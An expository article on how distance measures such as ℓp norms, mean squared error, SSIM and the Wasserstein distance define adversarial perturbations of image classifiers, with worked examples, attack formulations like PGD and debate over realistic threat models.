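# Distance measures for adversarial image perturbations: mean squared error, Wasserstein distance and perceptual colour distance

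## How a distance measure decides what counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". Many classifiers can be made to replace a correct label with a wrong one by a change too faint for a person to see. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons for studying this effect: somebody may attack a system in use, searching for the worst case exposes failures that random testing would miss, and the errors show a wide gap between machine and human vision.

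The alteration in an adversarial example must be limited, since anyone can change a classifier's answer by swapping the picture for a different one. Setting a limit requires a distance measure, a rule that takes two images and returns a number for how far apart they are. Several measures are in use, and which altered images count as adversarial examples depends on the one chosen.

### Pixels, perturbations and budgets

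A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, x. A greyscale picture has one brightness value per pixel, and a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. Files usually hold whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A classifier computes a score for each possible label and returns the label with the highest score. The perturbation, δ, is a second list of the same length, and adding it to x gives the altered image x′ = x + δ.

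A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and the distance measure is part of the description of what the attacker can do. For a measure D and a budget ε, Carlini and colleagues call x′ a valid adversarial example of an image x if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. The images within the budget form a "ball" around x, which under some measures is a cube or a more unusual shape.

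Most work on images takes D from the family of ℓp norms. For a perturbation with n entries, the definition is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2, the ℓp norm is Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and ℓ∞ is the size of the largest single change. The ℓ0 "norm" counts the changed entries and ignores the size of the changes. The count depends on what is treated as one entry. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a colour pixel once however many of its three values change, whereas an earlier ℓ0 attack counted each colour value separately.

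Engineers who work with images more often quote the mean squared error (MSE) or the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which restates the MSE on a logarithmic scale. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

MSE = (δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) / n = ‖δ‖₂² / n

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE), in decibels

so a higher PSNR means a closer match. Take a four-pixel image, x = (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), and alter it in two ways.

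| | Change spread over all pixels | Change to one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation δ | (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | (+0.2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Altered image x′ | (0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) |
| ℓ0 | 4 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| MSE | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| PSNR | 20 dB | 20 dB |

The two alterations are equally large under ℓ2, MSE and PSNR. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.15 allows only the spread-out change, and an ℓ0 limit of one pixel allows only the single-pixel change. If both altered images fool the classifier, each is an adversarial example under one of these two threat models but not the other.

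For images of the same size, ℓ2, MSE and PSNR always rank perturbations in the same order. When sizes differ, ℓ2 can give a different order from MSE and PSNR. An ℓ2 length of 0.2 gives a PSNR of 20 dB on four pixels and 60 dB on 40,000, so an ℓ2 budget means little without the image size.

### Two ways to attack

An attacker with a fixed budget searches the ball for the image on which the model does worst. "Worst" here means the highest loss, L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the model with parameters θ assigns less probability to the correct label y. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one line:

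xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises the loss. The attack moves every pixel by a step α in that direction. The projection Π then replaces the result with the nearest image inside the ball.

Suppose ε = 0.15 under ℓ∞, α = 0.1, and the gradient's signs on the four-pixel image are (+, −, +, −) at each of the first two steps. The first step leads to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7), which is within budget. The second leads to (0.4, 0.2, 0.8, 0.6), where every pixel has moved by 0.2, so the projection cuts each change back to 0.15. Projection under ℓ∞ clips each pixel's change separately, while projection under ℓ2 shrinks the whole perturbation by a common factor. With ε = 0.15 under ℓ2, the first step is already over budget at length 0.2, so the projection multiplies each change by 0.75.

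The distance measure affects both the step and the projection in PGD. Under ℓ∞, which counts only the largest change to any pixel, the best small step changes every pixel by the same amount. Under ℓ2, the best small step follows the gradient, so the pixels that most affect the loss change the most.

PGD can get stuck at one of the loss's many local peaks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much this matters by restarting the attack 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that PGD comes close to the best a gradient-based attack can do, although a rare higher peak could still exist.

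The other form of attack turns the problem round. It fixes the wrong answer and looks for the smallest change that produces it:

minimise D(x, x + δ), subject to the model labelling x + δ as t, with all pixels between 0 and 1

Optimisers handle the condition on the label badly, so Carlini and Wagner replace it with a penalty. They choose a function f that is zero or less exactly when the model returns the target label t. One that worked well takes the highest score among the other labels, subtracts the score of t, and sets any negative result to zero. The attack then minimises

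D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to succeeding relative to keeping the change small. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1; above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works. The optimiser minimises a quantity that includes the distance measure, so the measure must have a usable gradient. ℓ0 has none, so their ℓ0 attack runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly and freezes the pixels that matter least.

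Researchers report the result of a fixed-budget attack as adversarial accuracy, the share of images that the model still labels correctly, and the result of a minimum-distance attack as the average distance. Both figures overstate the model's robustness if the attack is weak. For example, earlier attacks had succeeded 0.5% of the time against defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded every time.

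Adversarial training puts the fixed-budget attack inside the training loop. At each step the trainer runs PGD on the current images, then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered versions. In symbols, Mądry and colleagues minimise over θ the average of the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all permitted δ. The same ball thus defines the attack, the training and usually the test. When its resistance is said to be high, the statement covers that ball and nothing outside it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*

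A 2018 paper on defences that fail gives an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ distortion with ε = 0.031, against an attacker with full access to the model. The accuracy figure is meaningful only with the norm and the value of ε.

### Where the norm constraint came from

The distance limit, or ball, grew out of a surprising result. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the perturbation of least ℓ2 length that would make a network return a chosen wrong label. They found one for every image they tried. On AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, measured as the square root of the MSE, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps. They had expected a classifier to withstand such changes because imperceptibly tiny perturbations do not normally change what an image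 shows.

They also compared adversarial perturbations with random noise, and the results suggest that size alone is a poor guide to how much a perturbation reduces accuracy. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left MNIST digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued for ℓ∞ in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Digital images often use 8 bits per value, so they discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. If every pixel changes by less than that, a classifier should not change its answer. This condition limits the largest change to any pixel, which is what ℓ∞ measures.

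Their explanation of why such small changes do harm also depends on ℓ∞. Part of a network computes weighted sums of its inputs. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude m, the sum shifts by εmn. This shift grows with n, while the ℓ∞ distance stays at ε. With 100,000 inputs, an average magnitude of 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the sum shifts by about 3.9, although no pixel changes by more than one brightness step.

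The argument from precision supports only very small budgets, however. On MNIST, the same paper used ε = 0.25, about 64 brightness steps, and a simple classifier then got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A change of that size is clearly visible. The paper justified it on the grounds that each pixel is essentially ink or no ink and that people read the altered digits without difficulty.

### Two purposes for one number

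The budget had therefore gained a second purpose. For photographs, it was meant to keep changes unnoticeable, while for digits it was meant to preserve the correct label. Unnoticeable changes do preserve the label, but so do many obvious ones, such as adding a thick black border to a photograph of a cat.

A researcher who tests a model on thousands of altered images cannot ask people to label each one, so each altered image keeps its original's label. If the ball of allowed images around the original is too large, it includes images that people would label differently, and the test counts sensible answers as errors, while a ball that is too small leaves out harmless changes. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel hardly alters its appearance, but for most images it is a large change under any ℓp norm. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly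 and left the search for a good one to later work.

Some researchers use one measure to limit the attack and others to describe the result. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, lists PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS among the usual checks on visibility. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, while LPIPS compares the internal features that a neural network computes for each image. Showing that people would miss the change requires experiments with viewers, even when the image scores well on these checks.

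The ℓp norms remain in use as much for their convenience as for their match to human perception. PGD projects after every step, so a 20-step attack on 10,000 images needs 200,000 projections. With ℓp norms, each projection takes little computation because it only involves clipping or rescaling. The Wasserstein ball, which limits the total brightness moved between pixels, weighted by distance, has no comparably fast projection. The simple shape of ℓp balls also makes it easier to prove a certificate, a guarantee that no change within the ball alters the model's answer. A measure closer to human vision also needs fast projections and manageable proofs, or researchers will be able to attack only a few images with it and won't be able to certify models.

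### Do attackers need small changes?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues objected to modelling security threats as small changes to a given image. They found well over fifty papers on defences in which the attacker is given a randomly drawn image and may change it only by a small ℓp distance, and they asked who would attack a real system under those rules.

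Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by how freely they can choose the input. The most restricted must make a change that nobody can detect. Others need only preserve the content, produce something that does not look suspicious, or deliver a particular message, and some face no restriction. They could find no compelling real case in which an attacker needed an undetectable change. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but the audience will tolerate cropping or a thick border. A spammer composes an image from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble. The usual example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car, but an attacker could knock the sign over instead. Gilmer and colleagues grant that a less visible attack may last longer or be easier to deny, but they argue that an attacker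 who cannot make an invisible change will use a visible one.

They supported this with a test on MNIST, using a model from Mądry and colleagues, whose adversarial training was then the best known defence against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. The attack left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone but could change the rest of the background without limit. Accuracy fell to 0%, though people could still read the digits easily. The altered images were so far from the originals that an ℓp ball wide enough to include them would also have included images of other digits. No ℓp budget can therefore include all the images that still show the same digit and exclude those that show a different one.

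Later evidence from phishing, where fake web pages imitate real brands, mostly agrees with their account. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, found no case in the AI Incident Database that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also examined pages that a commercial phishing detector could not classify confidently, and in a small subset found evasion tricks that were decades old. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, describe pages with blurry logos and added background patterns that got past a detector in commercial use. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, found that attackers had recoloured or removed logos in a collection of 451,000 phishing sites. Gradient-based attacks may still happen,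 since a successful invisible attack might never reach a database, and Apruzzese and colleagues say that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

The usual reply is that the ℓp ball is still a useful test even though it describes real attackers poorly. Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, agree that the ℓp threat model is "highly limited" and a poor match for real threats. They value it because it is defined exactly, so two laboratories can run the same test and compare results. They add that a model which fails against small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, likewise call robustness inside the ball necessary but not sufficient, and report that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved.

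The reply seems right as a defence of using the ball as a minimum test. It gives less support to the older hope, which Gilmer and colleagues attribute to Goodfellow's original paper, that solving the toy problem would help with harder ones. By 2018 the best solutions involved training models directly against the chosen norm, and the protection did not seem to carry over to other threat models. A wrong answer inside the ball counts against the model only if people would still give the altered image its original label. For this test, the limit on distance has to rule out changes that would alter the label, and requiring changes to be invisible is just a cautious way to do that.

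## Wang and Bovik's case against mean squared error

Long before anyone built an adversarial example, engineers compared images numerically to judge compression, noise removal and transmission. For more than fifty years, their usual measure was MSE. In *Mean Squared Error*, published four years before Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial perturbations, Wang and Bovik (2009) explained why engineers like MSE and why it predicts human judgements of images so badly. They extended most of the argument to every ℓp norm, so it also applies to the threat models that most attack papers use.

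### What MSE does well

MSE has no parameters to set and takes one multiplication and two additions per pixel. The corresponding ℓ2 distance is a metric in the mathematical sense. It is never negative, it is zero only for identical images, it is the same in both directions, and the distance between two images is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

The other ℓp norms with p of at least 1 are metrics too, but only ℓ2 preserves energy under the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. The total squared error is the same before and after the transform, so an engineer can measure it in whichever form is easier to work with.

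MSE is also convenient to minimise. It is convex, so it has no false minima where a downhill search could get stuck, and its gradient is proportional to the difference between the images. Errors from independent sources also add up. If a camera adds random noise with an MSE of 20 and a transmission link adds unrelated noise with an MSE of 30, the expected total is 50.

The last advantage is convention. Earlier papers reported MSE or PSNR, so a new paper that does the same is easy to compare with them. Wang and Bovik point out that this saves effort and keeps the habit going. Like the other advantages, convention has nothing to do with what people see. Wang and Bovik add that Gauss, who introduced the measure in its statistical form, had already noted that it was arbitrary as a measure of real loss.

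### The "Einstein" comparison

The article's best-known example is a photograph of Albert Einstein, altered in several ways. The table gives the MSE between the original and nine of the altered versions, calculated on pixel values from 0 to 255. It also gives their scores on SSIM and a later variant, CW-SSIM, where 1 means the images are identical.

| Alteration | MSE | SSIM | CW-SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
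| Brightness raised evenly | 309 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Contrast stretched | 306 | 0.928 | 0.938 |
| Scattered extreme pixels | 313 | 0.730 | 0.811 |
| Blur | 308 | 0.641 | 0.603 |
| JPEG compression | 309 | 0.580 | 0.633 |
| Gaussian noise | 309 | 0.576 | 0.814 |
| Small rotation | 590 | 0.549 | 0.917 |
| Slight zoom out | 694 | 0.505 | 0.925 |
| Small sideways shift | 871 | 0.404 | 0.933 |

The first six versions have almost the same MSE. The brighter one is still a good photograph, while the blurred and compressed ones have lost much of their detail. The shifted version looks almost the same as the original, but its MSE is nearly three times that of the blurred one.

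Wang and Bovik helped invent SSIM, so the fact that its scores match their own judgement of the pictures is weak evidence for it. But the case against MSE doesn't depend on SSIM, because readers can see that the six pictures differ in quality.

The figure by itself is evidence against ℓ2 but not against ℓ∞. Raising the brightness evenly to reach an MSE of 309 changes each pixel by about 18 levels. Gaussian noise with the same MSE changes some pixels by more than 50 levels, so an ℓ∞ limit of 20 would allow the brighter picture and exclude the noisy one. Wang and Bovik needed a more general argument to extend their case to the other norms.

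### Four assumptions behind every ℓp norm

An ℓp norm depends only on the sizes of the individual pixel changes. Anyone who uses one to predict how different two images look therefore makes four assumptions about vision, and Wang and Bovik built a counterexample to each.

One assumption behind MSE is that the arrangement of the pixels doesn't matter. Wang and Bovik added noise with an MSE of 404 to a photograph. They then sorted the original's pixels by brightness and rearranged the noisy copy in the same way. Each original pixel was still compared with the same noisy pixel, so every ℓp distance stayed the same. The noise looks much worse in the rearranged pair because the sorted image is smooth and has no detail to hide it. SSIM falls from 0.859 to 0.148.

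An ℓp norm also ignores how the error relates to the image. In their second demonstration, Wang and Bovik added the same error, with an MSE of 254, to two photographs. The error was fully correlated with the first photograph, so adding it had much the same effect as changing the contrast. It did not match the second photograph's content and visibly damaged it. SSIM is 0.931 for the first and 0.653 for the second.

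MSE also ignores the signs of the changes. Adding 20 levels to every pixel makes a picture brighter, while adding 20 to some pixels and subtracting 20 from others at random makes it grainy. The MSE is 400 in both cases, but SSIM is 0.982 for the brighter picture and 0.403 for the grainy one. Similarly, the perturbations (+0.1, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1) and (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1) have the same size under every ℓp norm.

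Finally, mean squared error assumes that all pixels are equally important. Wang and Bovik spread noise evenly over a portrait. The noise is obvious on the face and other smooth areas but hard to see where there is pattern or texture, an effect vision scientists call masking.

All four demonstrations work for any value of p, including ℓ∞. They also apply to a PGD attacker under ℓ∞, who can choose the sign of every pixel's change and alter a clear sky by as much as a gravel path. A limit strict enough for the sky is therefore stricter than necessary for the gravel.

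### How SSIM is computed

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, started from the hypothesis that human vision is adapted to pick out the structure of a scene. Lighting changes the brightness and contrast of a picture but leaves the shapes of the objects alone, so they compared the three separately. The comparison runs on small patches taken from the same place in both images. For a patch x in the original and a patch y in the altered image, let μ be the mean brightness, σ the standard deviation and σxy the covariance, which is high when the two patches are light and dark in the same places. Then

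l = (2μxμy + C₁) / (μx² + μy² + C₁)

c = (2σxσy + C₂) / (σx² + σy² + C₂)

s = (σxy + C₃) / (σxσy + C₃)

SSIM = l · c · s

The term l compares brightness and depends mainly on the ratio of the two means. This roughly agrees with Weber's law, which says that people notice relative changes in brightness more than absolute ones. If the mean of a patch rises from 100 to 118 and nothing else changes, l is about 0.986 while c and s stay at 1. This is why the brighter Einstein has such a high score.

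The term c compares contrast, and a given change in contrast lowers it less where the original contrast was high. The term s is close to the correlation coefficient between the patches, and it becomes negative when light and dark are swapped.

The constants prevent division by numbers near zero. For 8-bit images, C₁ is about 6.5, C₂ is about 58.5, and C₃ is half of C₂. Wang and colleagues call the settings behind these values "somewhat arbitrary" and report that the results hardly depend on them. The patch is a window of 11 by 11 pixels, weighted towards its centre, which moves across the image one pixel at a time. The image's score is the average over all positions. Implementations differ in these choices, so an SSIM value is fully defined only when the implementation is known. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) compares several common implementations.

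The 2004 paper tested SSIM on 344 compressed photographs, each rated for quality by 13 to 25 people. SSIM predicted the ratings better than PSNR and two other measures. All the distortions came from JPEG or JPEG2000 compression, so the test covered a narrow range of damage.

### Searching among images with equal error

An image with n pixels is a point in a space with n dimensions, and all images at a given MSE from an original lie on a sphere around it. The first six altered Einstein images lie close to one such sphere. They differ in the direction of the change, which does not affect MSE.

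A sceptic could reply that somebody chose those six by hand. Wang and colleagues therefore let a program search the sphere for the images with the highest and lowest SSIM. It begins with the original plus random noise and repeats two steps:

1. It computes the gradient of SSIM, removes the part that points straight towards or away from the original, and moves the image a little way up or down what is left.
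2. It rescales the difference from the original so that the MSE returns to its starting value.

The procedure resembles PGD, except that the gradient comes from a quality measure instead of a classifier's loss, and the projection puts the image back on the surface of the ball.

A noisy version of a small crop of a photograph of boats had an MSE of 2,500 and an SSIM of 0.3021. With the MSE held fixed, a search for higher SSIM reached 0.9337 and a search for lower SSIM reached −0.5411. The highest-scoring image kept the local structure of the original very well, but parts of the lowest-scoring image had light and dark reversed.

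This search can only expose flaws in MSE, since it looks for images with equal MSE but different SSIM. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, made the comparison fairer by also holding SSIM fixed and looking for the highest and lowest MSE, and found that both measures failed. In an example that began from noise with an MSE of 1,024, two images with equal SSIM both had obvious flaws, but one looked worse overall because its flaws were concentrated in a few places.

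To test which measure failed more badly, they generated pairs from ten photographs at ten noise levels, with the starting MSE doubling from 1 to 512. Five people, one of them an author, saw each pair beside the original and picked the better-looking image. At low noise levels they did no better than chance. With a starting MSE of 4, the images with the best and worst SSIM were indistinguishable, but at 128 all five people could tell which was better. When SSIM was the fixed measure, the viewers disagreed with one another at high noise levels, so those pairs didn't clearly show that SSIM had failed. Five viewers is a small sample, but they agreed closely on the pairs with equal MSE, and the result supports SSIM as the better guide to visible damage.

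### Shifted images and CW-SSIM

SSIM does no better than MSE on the shifted Einstein image. The shifted image scores 0.404, well below the noisy one's 0.576, because SSIM compares patches at the same position and the contents have moved. Wang and Bovik accept that this is a drawback and that it goes against the idea behind SSIM, since moving a picture sideways leaves its structure intact.

Their repair, CW-SSIM, applies the comparison to complex wavelet coefficients. A wavelet transform describes an image as a collection of small ripples of different sizes and orientations. In the complex version, each ripple has a magnitude, which gives its strength, and a phase, which gives the position of its peaks. When a picture moves slightly, the phases in any small region all turn by about the same angle. For matching sets of coefficients a and b from the two images, the score is

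[ (2Σ|aᵢ||bᵢ| + K) / (Σ|aᵢ|² + Σ|bᵢ|² + K) ] · [ (2|Σaᵢbᵢ*| + K) / (2Σ|aᵢbᵢ*| + K) ]

where K is a small constant and the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of the phase. The first factor compares magnitudes. The second equals 1 when all the phases have turned by the same angle, and falls when they have turned by different ones. CW-SSIM gives the shifted Einstein 0.933, above the noisy picture at 0.814 and the compressed one at 0.633.

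Wang and Bovik also report a test in which the experimenters drew ten standard digits and made 2,430 distorted copies by shifting, scaling, rotating and blurring them. A program then labelled each copy with the closest standard digit, without first aligning the two images. It got 40.4% of the labels wrong using MSE and 2.3% using CW-SSIM. CW-SSIM is designed to tolerate three of these four kinds of distortion, so the test shows that it works as intended but provides little evidence about other kinds of image change. The Wasserstein distance is also small for small shifts.

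Tolerance of shifts is not always desirable. *Understanding SSIM* (2020), a critical study of the index, gives the example of computer games, whose designers want edges to appear exactly where they put them.

### Is SSIM a form of MSE?

Within months, Dosselmann and Yang (2009) published a more damaging reply, *A comprehensive assessment of the structural similarity index*. They argued that SSIM and MSE are so closely related that SSIM can hardly be much of an improvement.

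For part of their evidence, they took 15 standard test photographs and made five sets of ten distorted versions of each, using noise, blur, compression, sharpening and coarser brightness steps. They ranked the ten images in each set by MSE and again by SSIM. The average rank correlation over the 75 sets was 0.9116, where 1 would mean that the two orders always matched.

They also applied Wang and Bovik's own method to SSIM. They made noisy, blurred and compressed versions of the photograph "Barbara", all with SSIM values between 0.45 and 0.50, and judged that these differed plainly in quality. After remaking the Einstein figure, they called it "rather special", because with a little more noise in one picture, or a little less blur in another, the SSIM values would no longer follow the visible quality.

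Dosselmann and Yang left out SSIM's constants and derived a formula that converts a patch's MSE into its SSIM and back. For one compressed photograph, the formula gave an SSIM of 0.577, and the true value was 0.586.

The link is easiest to follow for two patches with the same mean brightness. *Understanding SSIM* quotes an identity for the MSE within a patch, which it credits to Horé and Ziou:

MSE = σx² + σy² − 2σxy + (μx − μy)²

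With equal means the last term is zero and l equals 1. Putting the identity into the SSIM formula gives

SSIM = 1 − MSE / (σx² + σy² + C₂)

SSIM is then 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the patch's contrast. Larkin (2015), in *Structural Similarity Index SSIMplified*, reached a similar view in a different way, describing the covariance term as MSE "in disguise" and the whole index as an error scaled by how visible it is.

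The division has a large effect, however. If an attacker changes every pixel by 8 levels with random signs, the MSE is 64. SSIM falls to about 0.48 on a perfectly flat patch but stays near 0.99 on a busy patch with a standard deviation of 50. An ℓp norm gives the same value for both patches, which is the failing Wang and Bovik showed with their portrait.

The statistical result is also weaker than it looks. In one typical set, the MSE of the ten images ranged from 3.5 to 14,653, and any sensible measure would rank a barely altered picture above a ruined one. MSE and SSIM disagreed where the errors were closer in size. A noisy version with an MSE of 692 had an SSIM of 0.51, while a blurred version with an MSE of 567 had an SSIM of 0.12. The sets contained no simple changes of brightness or contrast, on which the two measures differ most.

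Dosselmann and Yang are more convincing when they say that enthusiasts had oversold SSIM. They quote a study by Bovik's own group in which SSIM correlated with viewers' ratings at 0.9393 and PSNR at 0.8709. SSIM improved on the older measure, which was already doing fairly well.

### Attack budgets on the same scale

Wang and Bovik wrote about damaged pictures, whereas an attacker usually wants a picture that looks undamaged. To compare an attack budget with their examples, we need to convert it to MSE. If every pixel value changes by k levels, the MSE is k², so an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels, roughly the 0.031 that defence papers often quote, allows an MSE of at most 64.

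| Change | Typical change (root mean square, in levels) | MSE | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AlexNet perturbation, Szegedy and colleagues | 1.7 | 2.7 | 43.7 |
| Viewers at chance, Wang and Simoncelli | 2 | 4 | 42.1 |
| Every value changed by 4 levels | 4 | 16 | 36.1 |
| Every value changed by 8 levels | 8 | 64 | 30.1 |
| Viewers see a clear difference, Wang and Simoncelli | 11.3 | 128 | 27.1 |
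| Every value changed by 16 levels | 16 | 256 | 24.0 |
| Einstein with noise, blur or compression | 17.6 | 309 | 23.2 |
| Best and worst SSIM, boat photograph | 50 | 2,500 | 14.2 |

The Einstein pictures lie just beyond a budget of 16 levels, and their MSE is almost five times the most that a budget of 8 allows. The demonstrations against the four assumptions have MSEs of 254 or more, so they also start at about 16 levels. They show that ℓp norms rank visible distortions badly, but they are much weaker evidence about changes that are only just visible.

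The viewers' results suggest that the objection weakens as the changes get smaller. At an MSE of 4, even a search designed to find the largest difference in quality produced pairs that nobody could tell apart, and Szegedy's perturbations of AlexNet were even smaller. A budget of 8 levels allows an MSE of up to 64, which lies between 4 and the 128 at which the differences were clear. The comparison is rough, because an MSE limit permits large changes to a few pixels that an ℓ∞ limit would forbid.

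Wang and colleagues designed SSIM to measure image quality, which they distinguished from the visibility of errors. They objected that earlier models of vision were based on experiments with barely visible patterns, whereas most image processing produces errors that are much easier to see. Stretching the contrast of their boat photograph made an obvious difference, but the result still scored 0.9168 because nearly all the structure survived. An attacker who wants a change to go unnoticed therefore can't rely on a high SSIM score. The score is more useful when the altered image only has to keep its label, as a photograph of a cat does when it is brightened.

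SSIM can also be very low for images that look alike. *Understanding SSIM* describes two copies of the Einstein photograph with a fine checkerboard pattern added, 6 levels up on one pixel and 6 down on the next. The pattern is reversed in the second copy, so the two differ by 12 levels almost everywhere. *Understanding SSIM* judges that the patterns have little or no visible effect, yet SSIM was very low and in many places negative. A change from 0 to 2 levels on a black patch is also hard to see, but it lowers SSIM to about 0.62, while a 2-level change on mid-grey leaves it above 0.999. Many programs convert the image to grey before calculating SSIM, so colour can be left out altogether. Critics picked these examples and judged them by eye, so the examples show that SSIM can fail, but not how often it does.

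An attack budget only has to be small enough that every image inside the ball still looks acceptable, whereas a quality measure has to rank distortions. The worst-looking direction determines the safe radius, and even changes in that direction are harmless when they are small enough. Wang and Bovik's argument does show how much a small ball leaves out. An MSE limit of 64 excludes an even rise in brightness of 9 levels, and the MSE of the shifted Einstein would be many times that limit. The argument is stronger at 16 levels, because some changes of that size look far worse than others.

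Wang and Bovik hoped that engineers would compare algorithms on several measures and choose according to the application, rather than abandon MSE or switch blindly to another measure. Wang (2011), in *Applications of Objective Image Quality Assessment Methods*, explained why MSE was still the usual target for optimisation. MSE is convex, differentiable and additive, and hardly any measure that predicts perceived quality well has any of these properties. This is too pessimistic about SSIM, which has the gradient that the search on the sphere requires.

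An attack can limit its perturbations with any similarity measure that has a gradient. *DASH* (2025) uses SSIM in place of an ℓp norm, and reports similar results with the learned distance LPIPS. *Anti-I2V* (2026), which perturbs photographs so that others cannot easily turn them into fake videos, uses PSNR and SSIM to check the finished images from six such methods. Their PSNR ranges from 31.4 to 33.7 dB, equivalent to a typical change of about 5 to 7 levels, and their SSIM from 0.80 to 0.86. The brightened Einstein had a much worse PSNR (23.2 dB) but a much better SSIM (0.987). The pictures are different, but the reversal shows how much a claim that a perturbation is "imperceptible" can depend on the score used. *Anti-I2V* argues that its own changes, made partly in colour, are less noticeable to people than either score implies.

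## Wasserstein attacks by projected Sinkhorn iterations

MSE, SSIM and the ℓp norms compare images position by position, so a one-pixel shift can count as a large change. The Wasserstein distance instead depends on how far brightness must be moved to turn one image into the other. Computer vision researchers often call it the earth mover's distance. If one image is heaps of soil and the other is the target landscape, the distance is the least work needed to turn the first into the second.

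Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed the Wasserstein distance as a threat model. They wanted a ball that covered ordinary manipulations such as shifting, rotating, scaling and distorting a picture. Their main contribution was a way to compute an approximate projection onto this ball in reasonable time.

### Moving brightness between pixels

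The Wasserstein distance treats brightness as mass that can move between pixels but cannot appear or vanish, so it can only compare images with the same total mass. Researchers usually divide each pixel value by the image's total, which gives every image a mass of 1. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, did this to MNIST digits, and Wong and colleagues did it to the images they attacked. This threat model excludes uniform increases in brightness, a limitation that later critics raised.

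Let x and z be two such images with n pixels each. A transport plan Π is a table with n rows and n columns, in which Πᵢⱼ is the mass that goes from pixel i to pixel j. A cost matrix C of the same size gives the price Cᵢⱼ of moving one unit of mass from i to j, usually the straight-line distance between the two pixels. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W(x, z) = minimum over Π of Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

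subject to Πᵢⱼ ≥ 0, Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ for every i, and Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ = zⱼ for every j

Each row of the plan must sum to its pixel's mass in x, and each column to its pixel's mass in z. Mass that stays in place has zero transport cost. The total cost and the constraints are linear in the entries of Π, so finding the plan with the lowest cost is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

Suppose a row of 20 pixels has its mass spread evenly over the left half, so that each of the first ten pixels holds 0.1 and the rest are black. One alteration shifts the whole block one pixel to the right. Another leaves the block in place but moves a fifth of its mass to the right half, again spread evenly.

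| | Block shifted by one pixel | 20% of the mass moved to the right half |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Pixels 2 to 10 | 0.1 each | 0.08 each |
| Pixel 11 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Pixels 12 to 20 | 0 | 0.02 each |
| Wasserstein distance | 1 | 2 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| ℓ2 | 0.141 | 0.089 |

The shift moves all the mass by one pixel, so its transport cost is 1 × 1 = 1. The other alteration moves a mass of 0.2 by ten pixels, so its cost is 0.2 × 10 = 2. No transport plan has a lower cost in either case. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, gives a formula for single-row images that confirms this. It adds up the mass in each image from the left, then sums the absolute differences between the two running totals at every pixel. For the shift, the running totals differ by 0.1 at each of ten pixels, which gives 1. For the other alteration, the difference rises from 0.02 to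 0.2 and falls back to zero, and the sum is 2.

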